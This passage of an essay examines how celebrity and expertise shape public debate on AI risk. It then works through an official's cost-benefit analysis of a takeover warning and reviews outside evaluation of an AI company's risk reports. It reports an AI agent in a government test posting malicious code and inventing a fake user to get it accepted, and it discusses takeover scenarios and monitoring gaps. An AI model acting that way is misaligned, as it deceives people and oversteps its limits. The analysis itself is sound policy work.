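There is better evidence on who gets heard. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted how often, up to September 2019, major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of news mentions going to the ten most mentioned academics | 76.9% | 70% |
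| Those ten academics' share of citations | 9.1% | 7.9% |
| Academics with no news mentions at all | 61.7% | 56% |

The researchers found no significant relationship between how often other academics cited someone and how often the news mentioned them. Ties to industry were the strongest predictor of mentions. Journalists said they return to people who reliably give quick, usable quotes, and some admitted reusing quotes from other outlets' articles. A researcher who has appeared in one story is therefore likely to appear in more.

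A newer study, *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?* by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, found a much wider range of speakers. It identified everyone whom ten German newspapers and magazines quoted about language models between November 2022 and April 2024. Musk and Altman each accounted for less than 3% of appearances. Businesspeople and scientists each made up about 30%. But among speakers with some expertise, people who build AI appeared twice as often as people who study or explain how it works.

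The two results are compatible, because the Reuters Institute compared academics with one another, while Lüders and colleagues counted every kind of speaker. Crowding out is well established among AI academics before ChatGPT, but not for the whole debate since then. Neither group measured whether readers ended up worse informed. Citations are a poor guide to who understands the risk of an AI takeover, since researchers can have thousands for work on image recognition.

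People who speak about the long-term risks of AI may not come from the field that builds it. In the Swedish articles examined in *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), mathematicians, economists and philosophers wrote most of the pieces on long-term risk, and no computer scientist wrote one. That could mean outsiders had taken over the subject, or that Swedish computer scientists were less worried or less willing to write about it.

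### The boldest claim gets the interview

Journalists also want experts who are available at short notice, communicate well and will state clear opinions, according to research that the science journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025) describes in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*. One of the most important factors is whether other journalists have already used the same person. German newspapers mostly chose well when they picked scientists to interview about COVID-19, but earlier research often found only a weak link between scientific expertise and media appearances.

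Suppose that of 100 researchers, ten are sure AI will kill everyone, ten are sure it is safe, and 80 are uncertain. A reporter who wants clear opinions from both sides will call one person from each group of ten. The field will then look evenly split to viewers, although most researchers are uncertain. This can happen even when both guests are honest and the reporter tries to be fair.

Headlines can exaggerate further. In only one example, the Danish paper B.T. claimed in a headline that Hinton had predicted AI would kill us within three years. Reporters' preference for clear opinions is well documented in other fields, but it is still an inference that this preference makes AI coverage more extreme than expert opinion.

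### Audiences copy one another

A famous person's first few supporters can attract more, even if nobody has learned anything new. Chellappoo cites an experiment in which researchers added artificial upvotes to online content, which made further upvotes significantly more likely. In a separate study, Reddit users ranked social influence low among their reasons for voting, so people may not notice when they are copying others. However, upvoting something is a much weaker commitment than believing it, and the experiment was not about AI warnings.

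Copying can mislead a group even when people copy only those who have been right. Huang's *Track Records* simulates a community whose members can see everyone's record perfectly. Under plausible conditions, choosing whom to believe by record still lowered the community's overall accuracy and kept it from finding its real experts. This could happen if everybody repeats an early leader's answers, because they all then acquire the leader's record and no one can see who would have done better alone.

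*The Emergent Basis of Expert Trust* reports a more hopeful result from a different model, which used real people's probability judgements as inputs. Simulated people gave more weight to peers who outperformed them, and they found good judges faster when they shared what they knew about reputations. So sharing reputations can help when trust starts from performance, but prominent figures in AI debates often became famous for something else, such as a film career or success in business.

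For AI, then, belief outrunning evidence in this way is a reasonable fear, but not something that experiments have shown.

### One bad forecast discredits other people's work

When a well-known expert is wrong, listeners may lose trust in people who had nothing to do with the mistake. Time recounts an argument on Joe Rogan's podcast in April 2025 about whether people without expertise should talk so much about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. The comedian Dave Smith defended doing so partly by saying that outsiders had been right about school closures and the origin of COVID-19 when credentialed experts were wrong. His opponent, the commentator Douglas Murray, later wrote that experts' serious mistakes had made public distrust "inevitable". But even if epidemiologists were badly wrong about schools, their mistake is almost no evidence about what military historians know.

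Such damage has limits. A 68-country survey published in 2025 found that most people in most countries trusted scientists, even after the arguments over the pandemic.

Something similar could soon happen with AI. Several prominent forecasters expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. If it hasn't by 2028, some people will take that to refute every warning about AI, including the findings of testers who never gave a date. The missed date would be a good reason to trust the forecasters less on timing, but a reason to trust other people less only to the extent that they relied on the same reasoning. Hinton's mistake about radiologists, for instance, is no reason to doubt what investigators found in the logs of the Hugging Face break-in.

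Nobody seems to have measured how much a failed AI prediction harms other people's credibility. A study could easily test this by telling some participants about Hinton's radiology forecast before showing everyone a safety report by researchers he has never worked with.

### A partisan spokesperson splits the audience

American Republicans have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. In *Party Cues in the News* (2020), the political scientists Merkley and Stecula argue that this was partly a reaction against Democrats. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 with an automated analysis of news coverage. According to Big Think, Republican scepticism rose after Democratic politicians sent more messages in support of climate science. Changes in opinion did not predict changes in the politicians' messages, so the politicians do not seem to have been simply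 following the public.

Some outside event could still have affected both, so Merkley and Stecula ran an experiment in which about 3,000 Americans read about the scientific consensus together with a message from a Republican or a Democrat. The results supported the same conclusion. This is good evidence that a spokesperson from the opposing party can make people reject something true.

However, politicians cannot divide opinion on everything. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that following the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate scepticism among conservatives but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. One likely reason is that many people form their views on evolution at home or in church. Few people grew up with a view on AI takeover, so it is more like climate change in the 1990s than evolution.

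Americans are much less divided over AI in general. According to Tech Brew (2025), Pew Research Center found that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans had been about 15 points more likely to be concerned. A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) found that between 84% and 87% of Republicans, Democrats and independents saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society.

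But there are signs of division on narrower questions. The parties still disagree about regulation, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which beliefs about AI's economic effects tended to follow existing political divides. YouGov found that fear of AI ending humanity rose sharply among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but not among conservatives.

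Opinions of a company can also split along party lines. OpenAI's reputation was one point better among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points better by May 2026, according to Axios (2026). Anthropic's gap was only one point, even after its quarrel with the Trump administration, so a president's hostility does not necessarily create a partisan split.

None of these polls shows that a partisan spokesperson caused the divisions. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) reported that, as of January 2025, nobody had explored how politics was shaping the debate over AI risk. The climate studies still give campaigners good reason not to let one party speak for them. If Republican voters hear about AI takeover mainly from Bernie Sanders and Hakeem Jeffries, some may decide the risk isn't real. The organisers of the 2025 statement were wise to recruit both Steve Bannon and Susan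 Rice.

### Rejecting a warning because of who gives it

The Republicans in the climate studies made the opposite mistake to a star-struck fan by rejecting a sound claim because they disliked the people making it.

Someone's wealth, rudeness or oddness, like a financial interest, may be a reason to ignore their warning, but it is not a reason to lower one's estimate of the danger. Anyone who concludes that AI must be safe because Musk warns about it is reasoning badly, whatever Musk's motives are. Many Americans seem to avoid this error, since large numbers told Quinnipiac both that they distrusted the heads of AI companies and that they feared for human survival.

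People can also overlook a warning because its author has too little status. De Cruz argues in *Prestige Bias* that academic philosophers' respect for prestige distorts their judgement of quality and filters out women, people of colour and people from poorer backgrounds. Levy (2024) similarly thinks, in *Non-Ideal Epistemology and Vices of Attention*, that prestige within philosophy helps determine which issues and voices get attention.

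People may have been slow to take AI risk seriously because the early warnings didn't come from someone famous. Yudkowsky described how an AI might outgrow human control in 2008, 15 years before Hinton left Google. Hinton deserved some of the extra attention he got, because AI had improved enormously in the meantime and he knew far more than Yudkowsky about how it worked. But listeners who took the basic argument seriously only when a famous scientist repeated it were responding to who was speaking, since the argument was no better than before.

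### When fame helps

Nobody can investigate every warning. A respected name is a quick but unreliable way to decide which ones deserve an hour's reading. It can also make a question respectable enough for other people to raise at work or in parliament.

Fame can also send people to someone who knows more. In 2013 the actor Angelina Jolie wrote about having a mastectomy after learning that she had a high risk of breast cancer, and urged other women to look into their own risk. Over the next 15 days, the number of American women taking the genetic test she had taken rose by 64%. The figure does not show how many of them needed it, but Jolie was directing readers to a test that could give them information about their own risk that she didn't have.

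In April 2023, just after Musk, Bengio and others signed a letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, German newspapers began to feature people who build AI and people who assess its ethics more often than ordinary users. Lüders and colleagues suggest that the letter may have caused this change, which did not last. If they are right, the famous signatories briefly brought better informed people into the debate rather than crowding them out.

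In *Celebrity Politics and Democratic Elitism*, Archer and Cawston (2021) later defended a limited role for celebrity. They argue that celebrities' influence over what people believe can be a valuable resource for theories of democracy that give leading figures a larger role than ordinary citizens, though it brings risks.

Whether a famous person leaves her audience better informed depends first on what they would otherwise have heard. If almost none of them know about a danger, even a rough introduction can help, because it displaces little other information. If they already follow the subject in a good newspaper, a careless remark can leave them less well informed. She also has to choose her sources well. Bono consulted the economist Jeffrey Sachs before campaigning on poverty in developing countries, whereas Robert De Niro sent viewers to an anti-vaccination film. She should claim no more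 than her sources do and let them answer the technical questions. It also helps if her audience doesn't see her as speaking for one political party.

Archer and colleagues would like celebrities to do this sort of research before they speak, but admit that expecting it is somewhat naive. They also consider making more experts famous. That would give better-informed people an audience, but it could also create more people like Hinton, whose fame gives weight to their opinions on matters well beyond what they know.

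Fame probably did more for the AI debate in 2023 than it can now. Back then, many people could learn from a one-sentence statement that serious scientists feared extinction. By December 2026 the subject was in the news constantly and most Americans were already worried, so one more famous signature could add little. A celebrity who wants to help now would do better to name a particular test or security report and ask her followers to read it.

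## How should an official act on a warning that cannot be settled?

Suppose an official who advises her government on technology has read about the lectures Paul Christiano gave in Toronto in November 2026. She can't judge the research behind them, and she has a week to tell her minister what to do.

### What Christiano claimed

Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued at full speed. Wells reports that by a takeover Christiano meant that AI systems would be making the decisions people now make about what happens on Earth, and that a president could no more stop them than you or I could stop the American military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards.

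Paul Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, over the next year, "we are looking more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk significantly above 10% if developers go full speed ahead without precautions. He also gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless development slows.

These numbers fit together. If the risk at full speed were the same every year and added up to 50% over three years, the yearly risk *h* would satisfy

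1 − (1 − h)³ = 0.5, so h ≈ 0.21

and 21% is indeed significantly more than 10%. If only a superintelligence could take over, his figures also imply that one built at full speed would have at least a 30% chance of doing so (0.10 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.3). The official can now see how much depends on the date. If she accepts that 30% but thinks superintelligence has only a 3% chance of arriving within a year, her estimate of the risk is about 1%.

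Christiano also proposed that companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which could take six to 12 months (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He admitted that few people share this view.

### Applying the five tests

Goldman's list of evidence begins with the arguments, and an official can most easily check the part of Christiano's case about security. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. The official's government security agency can ask the companies about this. If Christiano is right, slowing AI development later would be hard, because anyone who had stolen the methods could continue the work.

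The evidence also supports his main example of AI behaving badly. Field reports that he described a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which an agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub and invented a second user to persuade the people in charge to accept it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which apparently concerns the same test, confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, its usual safeguards against hacking were off, and it was trying to complete its assigned task. The test is therefore good evidence that developers cannot reliably keep an agent within limits, but much weaker evidence that an agent would seek power for itself.

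An official cannot check how soon AI research will outpace its human supervisors. Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month, but mathematics is unusually easy to practise and mark. He also pointed to METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was progressing. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive, although he expects superintelligence by 2030.

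Christiano is strong on two of the five subjects his forecast involves. He led OpenAI's work on making AI follow human intentions and was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, so he knows how training shapes a system and how to test one. His time in government also taught him something about how institutions respond. He isn't a specialist in computer security or forecasting. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, ranks him among the world's most respected and qualified safety researchers, though praise from someone less alarmed about AI would be more useful to the official.

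His track record is short but does not suggest that he tends to exaggerate. In February 2022 he publicly gave AI about an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025, which gives him a Brier score of 0.85, about as bad as the specialists' score in the 2022 tournament. He underestimated AI, but one forecast is weak evidence of his skill, and nobody has a track record of forecasting AI takeovers.

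Agreement among experts is the official's weakest test. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives a 20% chance that AI will improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Even Kokotajlo's figure doesn't imply a takeover. Greenblatt, in an August interview summarized in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), put the chance of some form of takeover by 2040 at 35–40%. Spread evenly over 14 years, that would be about 3% a year, but he expected most of the danger after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert, asked about mass deaths rather than takeover, gave a 1% chance by 2030 even if progress was rapid.

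The people who agree with Christiano are also not fully independent of him. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* lists Hinton and METR founder Beth Barnes on the committee that nominates the lecturers. METR began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and METR's estimate helped persuade the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts, so an official should not count Christiano, METR and the AI Futures Project as three separate sources. However, Christiano had already put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22% in April 2023, so he was not just following the warnings of September 2026.

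His interests could bias him in either direction. He sits on the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and a halt to work on algorithms would cost OpenAI a great deal. But he has spent his career on AI safety, so he would find it awkward to conclude that the danger was small. He said he was speaking as a private citizen, so the official should not take his figures as the board's opinion or assume that they rest on company secrets.

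### How much his warning should move her

The official should take Christiano very seriously on poor security and on how little control developers have over their agents. She should give less weight to his one-year forecast, which depends on subjects outside his expertise and is higher than most other people's.

Suppose she judges that he would be three times as likely to give such a warning if a takeover were coming within a year as if it were not. That likelihood ratio is a guess, so she also tries 1.5 and 10. The table shows how likely she should consider a takeover within a year after hearing him, depending on how likely she considered it before.

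| Her estimate before | If the ratio is 1.5 | If it is 3 | If it is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 0.75% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 2% | 3% | 6% | 17% |

Her starting estimate affects the result more than her opinion of Christiano does. After the five tests, her estimate is perhaps 1.5%, with a range from well under 1% to more than 10%, because a reasonable person could start anywhere in the left-hand column. Studying his biography for another week would barely narrow that range.

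### When a measure is worth its cost

She does not have to settle on a number before acting. A measure is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *r* is the share of that harm the measure would remove, *L* is the loss if the harm happens, and *C* is what the measure costs. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the lowest probability at which the measure pays for itself, its *break-even probability*:

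p = C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose a takeover would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year. The costs and effects below are invented to show how the rule works.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Benefit if p is 10% | Benefit if p is 1% | Benefit if p is 0.1% | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put outside evaluators in every leading company | $0.5 billion | 1% | $100 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion | 0.05% |
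| Make AI companies much harder to steal from | $20 billion | 5% | $500 billion | $50 billion | $5 billion | 0.4% |
| Halt work on training algorithms for six months | $1 trillion | 20% | $2 trillion | $200 billion | $20 billion | 5% |

Evaluators are worth their cost at all three probabilities, even on the table's assumption that they would prevent only one takeover in a hundred. Better security is worth its cost at 10% and 1%. The halt is worth its cost only at 10%, so on these figures the official would have to accept Christiano's estimate, or one close to it, before recommending it.

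Counting only takeovers prevented, the security measure falls $15 billion short at 0.1%. But it would also keep powerful models away from criminals and hostile governments, which a minister who thinks talk of takeover is nonsense may still want. Evaluators could also catch the smaller accidents that most experts and superforecasters expect by 2050. A halt has fewer benefits besides stopping takeovers.

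Even Erdil and Kokotajlo, whom Patel had expected to debate each other, agreed that either of their probabilities was high enough that governments needed a serious plan.

How much a measure would reduce the risk is as uncertain as the risk itself, and some measures could increase it. A halt could make an AI takeover more likely if only American companies stopped work and a less careful developer overtook them. Christiano himself argues that a slowdown works only if nobody can steal the research, which suggests that the official should recommend better security first, whatever she thinks of a halt.

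### Very large losses

The $100 trillion figure is also disputable because it excludes the value of lives. American government departments typically value preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, a takeover that killed all of the roughly 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4,400 trillion, and the halt's break-even probability would fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

Counting lives raises the cost of a halt too. About three million Americans die each year. If a six-month halt delayed cures that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, it would cost 150,000 lives, or about $2 trillion on top of the original $1 trillion. The break-even probability would then be

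$3 trillion ÷ (0.2 × $4,400 trillion) ≈ 0.3%

At an estimate of 1.5%, the halt now passes easily, though it clearly failed with the $100 trillion figure. So two officials could agree on how far to trust Christiano and still disagree about a halt, because one counts a takeover as an economic disaster and the other as the death of everyone.

Some critics think this shows that the whole method is flawed, because if the loss is large enough, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would justify almost any expense. Counting all the people who might ever live could make the loss thousands of times larger again. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger talks a man into handing over his wallet by promising an astronomical reward. The man thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger raises the reward until the man's expected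 gain exceeds the value of his wallet.

The objection is strong against tiny probabilities with no evidence behind them. At one in a trillion, the official could not tell whether a halt would make extinction more or less likely. But the objection is much weaker at 1%, or even at 0.1%. American nuclear regulators aim to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below about one in 10,000 a year, and few people think that gives too much weight to a small risk. There is also some evidence behind the worry about AI, including the nine runs in the British test. A sensible safeguard is to act on a low probability only if something other than the size of the loss supports it, and to check whether the measure would still be justified if the loss were ten times smaller.

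### Waiting for evidence

The official could also wait. Waiting is attractive when a measure is expensive and hard to reverse, and when better evidence is coming. But it allows any harm that the measure would have prevented in the meantime.

Suppose the official thinks there is a one-in-seven chance that the risk for the coming year is 10%, and that otherwise it is 0.1%. Her average is then about 1.5%. As before, the loss would be $100 trillion and a halt would cost $1 trillion. Suppose also that she would learn from three months of research which risk figure is right. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, waiting those three months would lose a quarter of the halt's benefit.

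| Choice | Net benefit if the risk is 10% | Net benefit if the risk is 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt now | +$1 trillion | −$0.98 trillion | −$0.70 trillion |
| Never halt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do the research, then halt only if the risk is high | +$0.5 trillion | 0 | +$0.07 trillion |

Waiting is the best choice here, and the research would be worth up to about $70 billion. But if the research took six months or more, waiting would gain nothing, because the halt would have too little of the year left to repay its cost. Real research is also unlikely to give such a clear answer. The case for waiting is weakest if Christiano is right, since he sees a meaningful risk within six to 12 months.

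Governments can make waiting safer by preparing to act quickly. A law that lets ministers order a halt does little harm if they never use it. By contrast, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, too late to help against a takeover in the next 12 months.

### Who could supply the evidence?

Several institutions already try to inform governments about AI risk without making them depend on whichever scientist is in the news. The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest thing to a scientific consensus. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit in Britain, and about 100 experts wrote the first full edition, released in January 2025. It summarises published research and does not recommend policies. Where the experts disagree, it describes the disagreement, so an official will learn why Hinton and LeCun differ but not which of them is right.

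However, the report is slow to reflect new events. Its second edition appeared in February 2026, months before the Hugging Face break-in. It also has to rely mainly on what companies choose to publish. And people who already distrust Bengio may distrust the report because he chairs it, although dozens of other people contributed.

The United Nations General Assembly set up its own scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from all over the world, serve as individuals and report once a year. Countries with no leading AI company have more say in it than elsewhere, which may make its findings easier for them to accept. But the United States, where most of the leading companies are, voted against appointing the members. A panel this broad also has to cover many subjects besides loss of control.

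Government testing institutes can produce new evidence in weeks. The British test gave ministers evidence that no survey could have, though 43 runs are too few for a precise rate. The 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsanctioned actions in that set-up is about 11% to 35%. Testing can also cause harm. The agent affected real people only because the institute had connected it to the internet, which the institute no longer does as standard practice.

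Structured forecasting, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and panel, can give an official the probabilities that scientific reports leave out. The forecasts are most useful for near-term questions, such as whether a company will report another break-in by its agents within six months, because nobody can yet check how accurate the long-range estimates of catastrophe are.

| Source | Speed | Access to unreleased systems | Who can weaken it |
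|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | About once a year, with short updates | Little or none | Governments that withdraw support |
| United Nations panel | Once a year | Little or none | Member states |
| Government testing institutes | Weeks | Often, if companies agree | Ministers and companies |
| Structured forecasting | Weeks | None | Funders |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Weeks | Yes | The company |

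### What METR could and could not confirm

Outside evaluators, whom Amodei wants in every leading company, can see far more than the other bodies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment early in 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's later work on Anthropic shows how much an official can learn from such an evaluator.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models is low. It claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. If they did, the report says, other protections would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

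In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic had trained or guarded them well. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

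METR's reviewers could tell the public whether Anthropic's conclusion followed from its evidence, and whether the private version of the report was less reassuring than the public one. Because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, they could not tell whether the evidence was accurate or complete. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it used neither power, and METR did not change its conclusions.

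The official can believe both their reassurance and Christiano's warning, because the reassurance covers the models of July 2026 and the warning is about models that companies might build in the following year. The reassurance will not last long, since it depends mainly on what the models could not yet do.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Three weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

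*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of its report, the company put the speed-up just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may have been true, but it hid from the public how close the speed-up was to 2.

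Greater access also came with more secrecy, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say which of them depended on hidden evidence, but it admitted that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. So an official who relies on METR's estimate is trusting its judgement of evidence the official cannot see.

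Testing a model directly does not remove the need for trust. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without harder tasks. For its September assessment of the next version, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic could also edit the published summary.

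Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR's independence is also doubtful, because some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and it shares a research centre with some of them. METR disclosed these ties itself.

The complaint about authority is right, and goodwill cannot fix the problem. The complaint about independence fits less well with what METR has published. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It also said that the report's evidence did not establish its conclusion. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published these criticisms. Still, METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall verdict each time, and outsiders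 cannot know whether it would be as frank about a finding that might stop a launch.

Preparing for an outside review can itself reveal problems. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases of its models getting into real outside systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth while collecting more transcripts for METR, the outside reviewer. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

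A government can remedy some of these weaknesses by passing laws that give evaluators access companies cannot withdraw, fund them through a levy on the whole industry, and let a few officials with security clearance read what the public cannot. The official in this example should immediately ask her minister for these laws and for better security. She should also name in advance the findings that would require him to reconsider a halt within days, such as a confirmed theft of a leading model or an evaluator's report that it can no longer conclude that the models are too weak to cause a catastrophe.
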